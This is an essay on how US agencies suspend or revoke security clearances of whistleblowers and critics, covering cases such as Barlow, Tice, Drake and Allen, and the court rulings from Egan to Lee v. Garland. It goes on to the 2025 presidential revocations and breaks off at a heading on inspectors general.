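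In 2001 Russell Tice, an intelligence officer, suspected a co-worker at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) of being a double agent. According to In These Times' *NSA Thwarts Whistleblower*, a counterintelligence officer told him that the FBI had investigated and found nothing. Tice then moved to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and raised the matter again. In bmartin.cc's *National Security Agency whistleblowers*, he says that someone forwarded one of his emails to the NSA's security office and that the agency then ordered a psychiatric evaluation. He had passed a routine evaluation nine months earlier. This time the psychologist found him paranoid, but an independent evaluation disagreed.

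A suspension on psychological grounds is especially hard for a critic to contest, because persistence can look like a symptom. Someone who keeps reporting a colleague after the FBI has found nothing may well be paranoid, but could also be right. MI5's investigators found no evidence of espionage against Klaus Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy. A psychologist can't learn whether Tice's co-worker was a spy by interviewing Tice.

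In February 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory for 17 years, published a journal article in favor of abolishing nuclear weapons. He hadn't reported any wrongdoing. *N.M. Nuke Activist Group Hires Fired LANL Nonproliferation Expert* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that the laboratory had cleared the article for publication. That same month, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014), Doyle's supervisor told him that senior managers wanted copies of everything he had published. Officials then declared that the article contained classified information. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet, reported that the laboratory's chief classification officer had overruled three subordinates who found nothing classified in it, and that the article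 remained freely available on the publisher's website.

An employer that decides what is secret can accuse a critic of breaking the rules by declaring something secret after the critic has said it. It can also keep the critic from responding. After leaving Los Alamos, Doyle told the Center for Public Integrity that he still couldn't discuss or even name the article, because doing so might breach his nondisclosure agreement.

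### Suspension without proof

The other ground for suspending Barlow was a telephone call in which a DIA security official reported that he had read a substantial amount of classified material after learning that he was losing his job. This would worry any security office, since a dismissed employee might be collecting secrets to take with him. But the Defense Investigative Service, which looked into the suspension, found that Barlow had done the reading before anyone told him. Brubaker wanted to dismiss Barlow partly for reading too little. In his final report, Bruggink wrote that Barlow had probably found out that Brubaker was checking whether he kept up with his documents, and had rushed to catch up.

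The reading room kept logs, which Brubaker had already consulted, so someone could probably have checked the date before suspending Barlow. The inquiry did not open until seven weeks after the suspension, and in March 1990 it recommended restoring his clearance. Brubaker himself told the investigators that Barlow was loyal and that he was not worried about Barlow releasing intelligence to unauthorized people. Leon Kniaz, the security director who had approved the suspension, later testified that the security allegations had not held up.

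Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, complained publicly in 2007 that the Corps had quashed an urgent request from troops in Iraq for heavily armored vehicles. In 2010 the Corps took away his clearances, alleging that he had improperly put a thumb drive in a restricted computer, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon whistleblower Franz Gayl is reinstated*. *Marine Corps About-Faces on Security Clearance*, by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group sympathetic to Gayl, instead says that the Corps faulted him for failing to hand over a flash drive he didn't have, and that the manufacturer couldn't match the serial number to any drive on record. The three years between Gayl's complaint and his suspension make retaliation harder to infer than in the case of Barlow, who lost his clearance within a month of speaking up.

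Defenders of the system say that supervisors don't decide clearance cases. Gimble (2006), then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, called this the most critical protection an employee has in *National Security Whistleblower Protection*. He told Congress that specialists in separate offices make the decisions. That should stop a supervisor from revoking a critic's clearance out of spite, but it protects less against suspension, which comes before the specialists have weighed anything. The office that suspended Barlow may have been entirely impartial, but it relied on what his supervisor had written about him.

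### Away from the work

People who lose access also lose their work, and agencies handle this very differently. The Marine Corps kept paying Gayl while he stayed at home, then tried twice to suspend him without pay. In October 2011, the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers, asked the board that hears such cases to block the suspension. It did not ask for the clearance back because the board had no power over clearances. The board agreed on October 13, and Navy adjudicators soon restored Gayl's clearance, according to an Office of Special Counsel announcement.

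CBS News reported that after the NSA suspended Tice's clearances in June 2003, it had him pump gas and clean its vehicles, and later unload furniture at its warehouses.

Barlow resigned from his post but stayed on at the Pentagon. Kniaz tried to find him an equivalent job there or at another agency, but had to tell every prospective employer that Barlow's clearances were suspended. Barlow took temporary assignments until January 1990, then turned down more because they were outside his field, and went on unpaid leave.

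FBI employees aren't paid during a suspension and can't easily earn money elsewhere, because they need the bureau's permission to take another job. Kurt Siuzdak, a lawyer for many of them, told The Washington Times (2024) that he knew of no case in which the FBI had let a suspended employee work for a private company.

Losing access also weakens the complaint. On the day Barlow received his notice, his supervisors sent him to sign away his access to compartmented intelligence on Pakistan, the subject of his complaint. (Such intelligence requires special permission on top of a clearance.) He could no longer look up anything that might have proved him right.

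Barlow had faced a milder restriction six months earlier, when he arrived at the Pentagon. The CIA blocked him from certain files, and a notice in the document room warned staff not to let him see them. He suspected this was connected to his time at the CIA, where in 1987 he had openly contradicted a retired general's testimony to Congress. His supervisor at the time and a senior CIA official took his side, and he had full access by late February. An access restriction evidently isn't hard to undo when managers want the employee to have the files.

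Access rules can also disqualify the people a critic wants to tell. Tice wanted to inform Congress about secret programs that he believed involved illegal activity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention*, the NSA told him that the congressional intelligence committees weren't cleared to receive his information, and that he should first go to an inspector general. Nobody in Congress had yet heard his information when a congressman suggested, at a February 2006 hearing printed as the House Committee on Government Reform's *National Security Whistleblowers in the Post-September 11th Era* (2006), that Tice should have approached the armed services committee instead.

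### The search

Once officials doubt an employee, they have a reason to look further, and they may find something they weren't looking for. That happened to one of the NSA staff who criticized Trailblazer, a surveillance program the agency had chosen over a rival called ThinThread.

In 2002 several of ThinThread's developers and Diane Roark, a congressional staffer, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that Trailblazer was a waste of money, a former congressional adviser recalls in Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*. They had a stake in the outcome. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reports that Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, rejected ThinThread because lawyers feared that it wouldn't work on a global scale and would collect too much data on Americans. But the inspector general's December 2004 report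 backed many of the allegations of waste, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*.

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, had helped the auditors with documents and interviews. The Intercept reports that in 2007 the FBI searched his home and those of the others who had complained. The NSA suspected Drake of giving information to the *Baltimore Sun*. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, but in 2011 they dropped all ten and accepted his guilty plea to exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. Five of the critics later sued. Their complaint, quoted by WhoWhatWhy, alleges that officials used a fabricated claim about leaks to search their homes and cancel their clearances, and that they lost their jobs as a result.

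Los Alamos went through Doyle's work in a similar way. Officials asked for all his publications and seized his computer, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Employee Gets Fired After Writing An Article Criticizing Nukes*.

### Suspensions at the FBI

The FBI's suspensions after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol are politically charged, and most of the public detail comes from the employees' lawyers. Marcus Allen ran background checks in the bureau's Charlotte office for cases arising from the attack. He challenged FBI Director Christopher Wray's testimony about undercover officers at the riot and passed information about it to colleagues. In October 2021 the Security Division opened an investigation under the allegiance guideline. The division's leaders believed he was trying to absolve the suspects. His office also reported that he refused to say whether he was vaccinated against COVID-19,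 although its policy required him to.

The FBI had some reason to investigate Allen, because an employee who wanted to clear the suspects could leave things out of their background checks. But Empower Oversight's *Complaint of Reprisal Against Federal Bureau of Investigation Employee* (2024) gives the account of a supervisor in the Security Division, who says that every co-worker interviewed said Allen had never given cause to question his allegiance. By the supervisor's account, an investigator concluded that suspending Allen wasn't warranted, so an acting section chief gave the case to someone else. The FBI suspended Allen in January 2022.

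Another investigator later found too little to justify revoking the clearance, and the adjudicators sent the file back for the same reason. Investigators kept looking and found that Allen had missed some damaging information in two out of hundreds of background checks. The section chief wanted to treat this as sabotage. The file eventually grew to more than 1,700 pages. In May 2023 the FBI revoked Allen's clearance, nine days before he testified to a House subcommittee.

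The supervisor has a grievance too, because the FBI later suspended him. Empower Oversight also represented Allen. But much of the story, such as the reassigned case and the returned file, is specific enough for an inspector general to check.

Garret O'Boyle, an FBI agent, lost his pay because the bureau alleged that he had leaked information to the media. He denies it and says the suspension left his family homeless. If he did leak investigative material, the bureau had a serious reason to suspend him, whatever he had reported. The Washington Times also describes Stephen Friend as a whistleblower and agent who testified in May 2023 and lost his clearance and pay. It doesn't give the FBI's reasons, so we can't tell from its account whether the bureau was punishing Friend for his complaints.

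In another case, investigators' questions are better evidence of their motives than either side's account. An unnamed FBI employee told the bureau that he had been near the Capitol on January 6, and it suspended him in March 2022. His lawyers concede in Empower Oversight's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure* (2024) that the bureau had a legitimate reason to investigate. But interviewers then used a printed outline to ask his colleagues whether he had voiced support for President Trump or objected to the COVID-19 vaccine, and warned them that refusing to answer could put their own clearances at risk. Neither answer would help establish whether he had entered a restricted area, which is a fair security question.

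### Why a full search usually finds something

Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Shaffer, an Army reservist, told the 2006 hearing that the military had pursued him over $67 in phone charges, and that he would gladly have paid them. He had just commanded an operating base with millions of dollars' worth of equipment, so officials had plenty to check. He said his colleagues believed that if officials want to come after you, "they are going to find something".

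Suppose an office has 20 rules about handling information, 5% of the staff break any given rule in a year, and breaking one rule doesn't make a person more likely to break another. The chance that a person keeps all 20 rules for a year is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a full search would find a breach by about 64% of the staff. If investigators go back three years, there are 60 chances to break a rule, and the figure rises to 95%.

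At that rate, about 640 people in an office of 1,000 have broken a rule this year. If managers order a full search of only the ten people who complained, they can expect to catch about six, all of whom really did break a rule. The other 635 or so offenders keep their access because nobody checked them. The six breaches don't show that complainers are more careless than their colleagues, since a search of ten people chosen at random would have found about as many.

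The rates are invented, and in practice the same careless people tend to break several rules, so the share of staff with at least one breach would be lower than 64%. If the same 5% of staff committed every breach, a full search would catch only that 5%. Most offices probably fall between these two figures.

Officials can also choose which known breaches to act on. Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat, complained at the hearing that President Bush's adviser Karl Rove still had a clearance despite evidence that he had mishandled classified information about a CIA officer. Bush had said Rove would keep it unless prosecutors charged him with a crime. Waxman contrasted Rove with the witnesses, who had lost their clearances without being charged.

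Commanders can write a rule that applies to only one person. Samuel Provance, an Army specialist, spoke to the press about the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. He testified that he had revealed nothing classified and that the Army suspended his clearance for disobeying a written order not to talk about the prison. He knew of nobody else who had received such an order.

### The wait

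Long delays also affect people who aren't whistleblowers. David Tenenbaum lost his access in 1997 over allegations that he was spying for Israel. Investigators never substantiated them, but he didn't get his clearance back until 2003, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. A slow system can harm a critic even when nobody intends it, and it lets a vindictive manager punish one without proof. Gayl called his dispute with the Marine Corps "a seven-year nightmare" in Federal News Network's *High-profile Marine Corps whistleblower's suit settled* (2014).

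| Employee | Time lost | How officials resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Seven months until investigators recommended restoring his clearance; he never regained compartmented access | Pentagon reports in 1991 and 1993 found no reprisal; Bruggink found "no injustice" in 2002 |
| Gayl | About a year on paid leave | Clearance restored in 2011; settlement with an award in 2014 |
| Tice | Almost two years, until the NSA dismissed him in May 2005 | Two inspectors general found no impropriety |
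| Drake | Five months on paid leave, then resignation in April 2008 | The Pentagon's inspector general found no reprisal |
| Doyle | About 18 months contesting the classification, then dismissal in July 2014 | The Energy Department dismissed his first claim; a second went to mediation |
| Allen | More than two years without pay | Clearance restored in May 2024; settlement with back pay, after which he left the FBI |

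The dates for Tice's dismissal and Doyle's dispute come from Democracy Now!'s *National Security Agency Whistleblower Warns* and Center for Public Integrity's *Fired Los Alamos nuclear expert files appeal*. Gayl and Allen got the best outcomes, but they settled, so nobody ruled on whether their agencies had retaliated. Los Alamos described Doyle's dismissal as one of a series of layoffs. The head of the agency that oversees the laboratory asked an inspector general to investigate whether the article had contributed, according to Physics Today's *Investigation launched to review Los Alamos scientist's firing* (2014). *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* (Jacobson, 2015) reported that Doyle's second claim had reached mediation by January 2015.

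Restoring a clearance doesn't undo the harm of suspending it. After the Pentagon restored Barlow's clearance, he still had trouble getting access for a ten-day job there. The unnamed FBI employee waited from March 2022 until January 2024 for even part of his investigative file, and he retired before the bureau decided his appeal.

Official statistics capture very little of this. Gimble told the 2006 hearing that his office had found only 19 complaints of clearance abuse in fifteen years and had substantiated none. He thought the safeguards might explain the low number, but people with a complaint may also have had nowhere to take it. Barlow said an official at the Office of Special Counsel had told his lawyer that neither that office nor the board would take his case, because it was highly classified and involved clearances. He didn't file a complaint there. The 19 complaints, none substantiated,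 are some evidence that proven abuse was rare at the Pentagon, but they reveal little about how many people gave up.

### When the critic has also broken a rule

People who report wrongdoing sometimes commit it too. If a complaint gave them immunity, anyone expecting to lose a clearance could file one first. In 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found reprisal against an employee of a Navy cyberwarfare group. But in another case, described in The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report*, it concluded that the whistleblower's disclosures had not driven the decision about his clearance.

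Drake's suspension is difficult to call retaliation. He admitted to the FBI that he had given a reporter unclassified information, some of it marked for official use only, and acknowledged that he might have passed on classified information too. The NSA suspended his access as agents prepared to search his house, as it normally did when it learned of a criminal allegation. Leaving someone in that position with top-secret access would be strange, whether or not he had helped an auditor. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* accepted that his help with the audit was protected, but found that the officials who acted against him in 2007 and 2008 hadn't known about it and so could not have been retaliating.

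That reasoning covers only the people who signed the papers. A manager who knows about a complaint can point investigators toward the employee, and everyone after that can act honestly. The inspector general reported no evidence that this had happened to Drake. But Drake had also complained that the NSA shrank his duties in 2004 and 2005, much closer to the audit, and the inspector general declined to examine those years because they were too long ago. The office had reviewed five months out of ten years, according to Common Dreams' *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015).

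Barlow's case is closer. Bruggink found that Barlow couldn't reasonably have believed the CIA witness had lied, because people who were at the briefing had told him otherwise. Bruggink also found that Barlow had threatened to discuss classified information with congressional staff and that it took a direct order to stop him. Brubaker had written in April, three months before the briefing, that the office could let Barlow go within a year. On this evidence, Brubaker may well have dismissed Barlow anyway.

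Other officials who studied the case disagreed. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 1991 that Barlow's conversations with Brubaker were protected disclosures, although it thought Brubaker would have acted without them. The State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, wrote that Barlow's life was "a shambles" because he had voiced unpopular views within the system, and later withdrew his approval of the 1993 report. GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997) found that the investigators' files didn't fully support their conclusion that there had been no reprisal. Bruggink never saw the transcript of the disputed briefing, because the government invoked the state secrets privilege. Barlow also had some reason to be suspicious of the CIA, since the government didn't try to defend the accuracy of the 1987 testimony he had contradicted. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that his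 broader allegations, about Pakistan's purchases and officials hiding them, were eventually corroborated.

The dismissal is easier to defend than the suspension. Bruggink thought it understandable that officials would promptly cut off access for someone about to leave, and he called clearances "inherently matters of grace". But Barlow stayed at the Pentagon and needed the clearance to find another post there, and the evidence against him was discredited within months.

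The seriousness of a breach also matters. Suppose that, instead of 5%, only one person in 1,000 breaks each of the 20 rules in a year. A full search would then catch about 2% of the staff, so finding such a breach would be evidence about the person who committed it. Passing secrets to a foreign government is that rare, but a stray thumb drive probably isn't. For lesser breaches, the useful evidence is how the agency treated people who did the same thing and never complained. An employee can rarely get it, because the security office holds the files on everyone else.

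## Why courts seldom overturn clearance decisions

An employee who thinks an ordinary company fired her on a pretext can sue. A judge can order the company to hand over its files on colleagues who did what she was accused of, and a jury can decide whether the stated reason was the real one. Federal employees who lose a clearance almost never get that far, mainly because of a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a laborer at a submarine base, whose case did not involve criticism.

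### What Egan asked for

Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that services Trident submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. Every job there was sensitive, so even a laborer needed a clearance, and the Navy kept him off the submarines while it checked his background. In 1983 it refused to clear him. It cited convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions he had left off his application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Egan answered that he had paid his debt to society, that he hadn't thought the form asked about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy fired him because he couldn't hold the job without a clearance.

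Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissals (and which kept the Marine Corps from suspending Franz Gayl without pay). He wanted the board to decide whether the Navy had good enough reasons to refuse him a clearance. The Navy argued that the board should check only whether the job required a clearance and whether officials had followed the right procedure, which would have left Egan almost nothing to argue about. The board agreed with the Navy, an appeals court reversed the board's decision, and in February 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy by five votes to three.

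In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun (1988) based part of the majority's reasoning on the civil service statute, which lets the board review dismissals and a few other "adverse actions" but doesn't list the refusal of a clearance among them. He also thought the board's standard of proof didn't suit clearance decisions. The board upholds a dismissal if the evidence makes the agency's case more likely than not, while clearance officials are supposed to resolve doubts against the employee. Suppose officials think there is a one in ten chance that an employee will sell a secret. They should refuse him a clearance, but a board that asked whether he was more likely than not to sell it would have to rule in his favor.

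Blackmun also wrote that the president's power to control secrets comes mainly from his role as commander in chief and doesn't depend on Congress. He reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do, and that an outside body without the expertise can't judge how much risk is acceptable. Courts would therefore not intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

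Justice White objected in dissent that an employee who claimed officials had labeled him a security risk because of false allegations could no longer demand a hearing. He noted that none of the evidence against Egan seemed to be secret, and that the board could review classified documents in private if necessary.

Egan disagreed with the Navy about how much his record mattered, which judges are badly placed to decide. He hadn't accused the Navy of lying or of retaliating against him. According to the Supreme Court transcript, the government's lawyer said at oral argument that the most plausible reading of the statute was the board's, under which it could review procedure but not substance. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the case was originally about what Congress had intended, and that officials and scholars have since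 cited it for broad and even unchecked presidential power. Fisher reviewed more than 180 decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009).

### From weighing the record to ignoring the motive

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, religion, sex or national origin, or to retaliate against people who complain of discrimination. Employees usually try to win such cases by showing that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. In *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that they can't challenge a clearance decision this way. The Justice Department had refused to clear applicants who had lived abroad for a long time, and they alleged national-origin discrimination. To determine whether the department's reason was a pretext, the judges would have had to decide how much a long stay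 abroad matters to security.

The same court went further in 2024. Jason Lee, a Chinese American intelligence officer at the FBI, lost his clearance after failing polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014. He appealed inside the Justice Department, which ordered a third test in 2018. Before it began, he admitted that he had been a source for news articles about what he considered improper polygraph practices at the bureau. The test ended when he refused to answer more questions about what he had told the media. The department upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him. Lee alleged that the examiners had discriminated against him and that the last one had failed him in retaliation for the articles.

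In *Lee v. Garland*, Katsas (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that courts could not hear any of Lee's claims, even the constitutional ones. Judges at that stage of a lawsuit assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lee lost even on the assumption that an examiner had failed him for talking to reporters.

Katsas relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some issues entirely to Congress or the president. He argued that constitutional claims often require a judge to determine the government's motive, which a judge can't do in a clearance case without weighing the decision itself. Lee's complaint, for example, cited the examiners' questions about Chinese dialects as evidence of bias. But an investigator worried about Chinese espionage might ask a fluent speaker the same questions for honest reasons, so a judge would first have to decide how relevant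 they were.

Other courts have reached similar results. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, rejected a former Department of Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). HRD's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* adds that officials had delayed for a year and then withdrawn a job offer. The judges treated the delay as a denial, and so held that they couldn't review it. On that reasoning, an agency can escape review without ever making a decision. This is worrying because suspensions at the FBI have lasted well over a year.

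### What employees can still challenge

Some of the surviving protection is older than *Egan*. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer at a Navy contractor who had lost his clearance over alleged Communist associations without being able to question his accusers. The Court held that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorized a system without such questioning, but it didn't hold that the Constitution always guarantees it. In 1960, President Eisenhower issued an order giving contractors' employees a hearing and, with exceptions, the right to cross-examine. As a result, a contractor's sonar engineer can question hostile witnesses today, while a Navy civilian can't. Because this protection comes from a presidential order, a president could revoke it. White quoted *Greene* in his *Egan* dissent because he thought the majority was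 now treating silence as authorization.

The most promising case for critics came less than four months after *Egan*. A covert technician at the CIA, known in court as John Doe, told a security officer in 1982 that he was gay. He said he hadn't had sex with foreign nationals or given secrets to his partners, and a polygraph officer told him he had passed the test. The director fired him anyway under a statute that let him dismiss employees whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Doe couldn't dispute the director's judgment of the national interest but could still argue that the dismissal was unconstitutional. The government warned that such lawsuits would mean "rummaging around" in the CIA's affairs. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered that courts already heard discrimination suits against the agency and could limit what the plaintiff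 could see.

For years it was unclear whether *Webster* applied to clearances. Goldberg wrote in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* that the D.C. Circuit had never entertained a constitutional challenge to an individual clearance decision, but that several judges in Washington seemed open to the idea. Katsas rejected that idea in *Lee*. He read *Webster* as a case about a director's statutory power to fire people, not the president's own power over secrets. That distinction is hard to see from the employee's side, since the CIA fired Doe, the plaintiff in *Webster*, after its security office decided that he was a security threat.

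Courts can still ask whether an agency followed its own procedures, and they sometimes intervene when it dismisses people. In July 2026 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers fired over diversity-related assignments appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government then asked the full court to review the ruling, as Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reported. Even if the officers get to appeal, the agencies may well reach the same decision again.

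Employees can also challenge how officials gather information. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit considered whether agencies could ask clearance applicants about illegal drugs and mental health. It heard the case because nobody was asking it to restore a particular clearance, but it allowed the questions. Someone facing questions like the ones FBI interviewers asked about support for President Trump might be able to use this precedent, though winning would only stop the questions.

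### Lies told to a security office

Wilfred Rattigan, a Black FBI official of Jamaican descent who had converted to Islam, worked in the bureau's office in Riyadh. In October 2001 he accused three supervisors of discrimination. In November an agent whom one of them had sent to Riyadh for 21 days began to suspect that Rattigan was under Saudi influence. The agent wrote a memo about Rattigan's Saudi clothing and about parties with "nurses" who he suggested were prostitutes. Another of the accused supervisors forwarded the memo to the Security Division, which judged the concerns unfounded. Rattigan kept his clearance, sued for retaliation and won $300,000 from a jury.

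In *Rattigan v. Holder*, Tatel (2012) reasoned that the Supreme Court had protected the predictions of trained security staff, and that a colleague who passes on a suspicion isn't making one. But the government argued that employees would keep their doubts to themselves if a jury could later judge whether those doubts were well founded. Tatel found this argument "quite powerful", so he threw out Rattigan's award and allowed claims over colleagues' reports only if someone had knowingly reported false information out of retaliation or discrimination. Security officers gain nothing from lies, and juries routinely decide what a person knew. For example, in response to the allegation about "nurses", Rattigan said his colleagues knew he was dating an actual nurse, whom he later married.

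Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He thought *Egan* protected the whole process, including the report that starts it, and that only Congress or the Supreme Court could change that.

Blaisdell's *Title VII Challenges to Security Clearance Referrals* treats the ruling as an exception in a "nearly unbroken line" of dismissals. Rattigan still lost when the case went back to the trial court, and he lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Rattigan v. Holder* (2015). He asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Justice Department urged it not to in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2016).

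The exception does little for most critics. Title VII protects complaints about discrimination, so an employee who reports a faulty weapon or a false statement to Congress needs a different law. The exception also doesn't cover an official's honest mistakes. One official said that Richard Barlow had learned he was losing his job and had been reading classified files after that. The official had the timing wrong, but Barlow would have had to prove that the official knew this.

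### The president's own revocations

In the older cases, employees accused officials of hiding their real motive. In 2025 President Trump began revoking clearances himself, in signed orders that often stated political reasons.

| Target | Date | Reason the order gave |
|---|---|---|
| 49 former intelligence officials | January 20, 2025 | In October 2020 they had signed a letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop, which Trump called election interference |
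| John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser | January 20, 2025 | His memoir had risked exposing classified material |
| The law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey | March and April 2025 | Mainly the clients and causes they had taken on and the lawyers they had hired |
| Mark Zaid and 14 other named people | March 22, 2025 | Their access was no longer in the "national interest" |
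| Chris Krebs, former head of the government's cybersecurity agency | April 9, 2025 | He had suppressed conservative views while in office and had falsely denied that the 2020 election was rigged |

The order against Krebs also suspended clearances at his employer, the security company SentinelOne, and directed officials to review his time in government for, among other things, unauthorized disclosure of classified information. Trump revoked his clearance before anyone had looked for the kind of conduct that would normally justify it.

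The main court rulings have come from the lawyers' cases. The orders against the law firms suspended all their employees' clearances "pending a review of whether such clearances are consistent with the national interest" (quoted in The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*). They also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and required government contractors to say whether they had hired the firms (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). Perkins Coie had advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in that election, according to a news report reposted by Practice Source.

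Four district judges ruled for the firms between May and June 2025. In the WilmerHale case, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) struck down the order "in its entirety as unconstitutional". Paul Weiss made a deal with the White House instead of suing (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders*, 2026).

Zaid represents government employees, including whistleblowers, in national security cases. The March memorandum put him on a list with Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). He sued in May 2025, calling the revocation of his clearance "improper political retribution", Law & Crime reported. That December, Judge Amir Ali ruled that the government could not apply the memorandum to Zaid, according to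 AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). The government restored his clearance but said agencies might try to revoke it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

The Zaid case also affects whistleblowers, because a client can't discuss classified facts with a lawyer who has no access to them. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief supporting Zaid that retaliatory revocations would make it harder for people in national security cases to find lawyers.

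The government appealed the Zaid ruling on January 6, 2026, according to *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore, 2026). On March 2 it moved to drop its appeals in the law firm cases, but it reversed course the next day, and the D.C. Circuit let those appeals continue. The court heard both disputes on May 14. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* said a decision on the firms was expected within weeks, and quoted a lawyer who thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of winning. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the Justice Department had asked the court to judge each section of the orders separately, so that it could win on clearances even if it lost on everything else. The Zaid appeal was still undecided in late June 2026.

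### The case for leaving it to the executive

Secret evidence is probably the best reason for judges not to review clearance decisions. Suppose Britain had cut off Klaus Fuchs's access in 1949 and he had challenged this in court. The evidence against him came from intercepted Soviet messages. To defend its decision, the government would have had to reveal that it could read them or ask a judge to rule without its best evidence. Letting a judge inspect the evidence privately, as White suggested, would help, but Fuchs still couldn't have answered evidence he wasn't allowed to see.

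Even with all the evidence, a judge would be reviewing a prediction about whether someone will betray secrets. Someone with close relatives in a hostile country may have done nothing wrong, so there is no misconduct to prove or disprove. If a judge restores the access of someone who later becomes a spy, the agency head has to deal with the consequences, not the judge.

Limiting lawsuits to claims about an agency's motive wouldn't keep them rare. Agencies revoke most clearances for reasons such as crime, drugs and dishonesty, but many of the people who lose them will have complained about a manager at some point. Each could allege retaliation and demand files. Officials who expected this might leave a doubtful employee in place to avoid a lawsuit, even though the clearance standard requires them to resolve doubts against the employee.

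### What deference leaves out

At the May argument, a government lawyer said that the president could revoke someone's clearance because of their race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that courts could do nothing about it (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). This position follows fairly directly from *Lee*, though it sounds outrageous.

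A case in which an official is accused of demanding a bribe shows what is wrong with the rule of deference. The arguments for deference are about assessing the risk that someone will leak and how much the evidence should count. A judge doesn't need to assess either to decide whether an official demanded a bribe. If the official wrote the demand down, the case might not involve any secret evidence.

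Scalia pointed out in his *Webster* dissent that judges won't review a decision to prosecute even if the defendant alleges that personal animosity prompted it. But the defendant still gets a trial, where the prosecutor has to prove the charge. An employee who loses a clearance gets no such trial, so if courts ignore the motive, a judge may never examine either the motive or the evidence.

Katsas would reply that motive and risk can't be separated. That is convincing in some cases but not in others. Egan's dispute was entirely about risk. Lee's was mixed, because a security office could reasonably worry about his refusal to say what he had told reporters, whatever the examiner thought of the articles. Bolton's is mixed too. Trump had an obvious grudge against him, but the charge that Bolton exposed secrets in a book is a claim about risk.

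The case of the 49 officials is mostly about motive. Signing a political letter is very weak evidence of whether someone will leak, and according to Trump's order, the signers had sent the letter to the CIA's prepublication review board before releasing it. The law firms' case is similar. According to Texas Lawbook, their lawyer, Paul Clement, told the court that the government had offered "no merits defense" of the suspensions. He also said the suspensions covered everyone at a firm, including people about to serve as military reserve officers. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh each person under thirteen guidelines. If nobody did that, a court that blocks the suspensions isn't overruling anyone's expert prediction.

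The government maintains that the president may act on his own judgment. In its appeal in the Zaid case, it argued that courts have no standards for evaluating such judgments, even when a plaintiff raises a constitutional claim, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported that the judges pressed the government on its use of "national interest" alongside "national security". The difference matters because almost any political goal can count as a national interest, while the ordinary clearance standard is limited to national security.

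A three-judge panel can't overrule *Lee*, so the judges must either follow it or explain why these cases are different. The easiest difference to point to is that the lawyers got no individual review. A ruling on that ground would restore their clearances, but an agency could get around it fairly easily. It could open a file on Zaid, search it for a breach of the rules and revoke his clearance again, citing a security reason, which would put him in much the same position as Lee.

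## What inspectors general can do about retaliatory clearance actions

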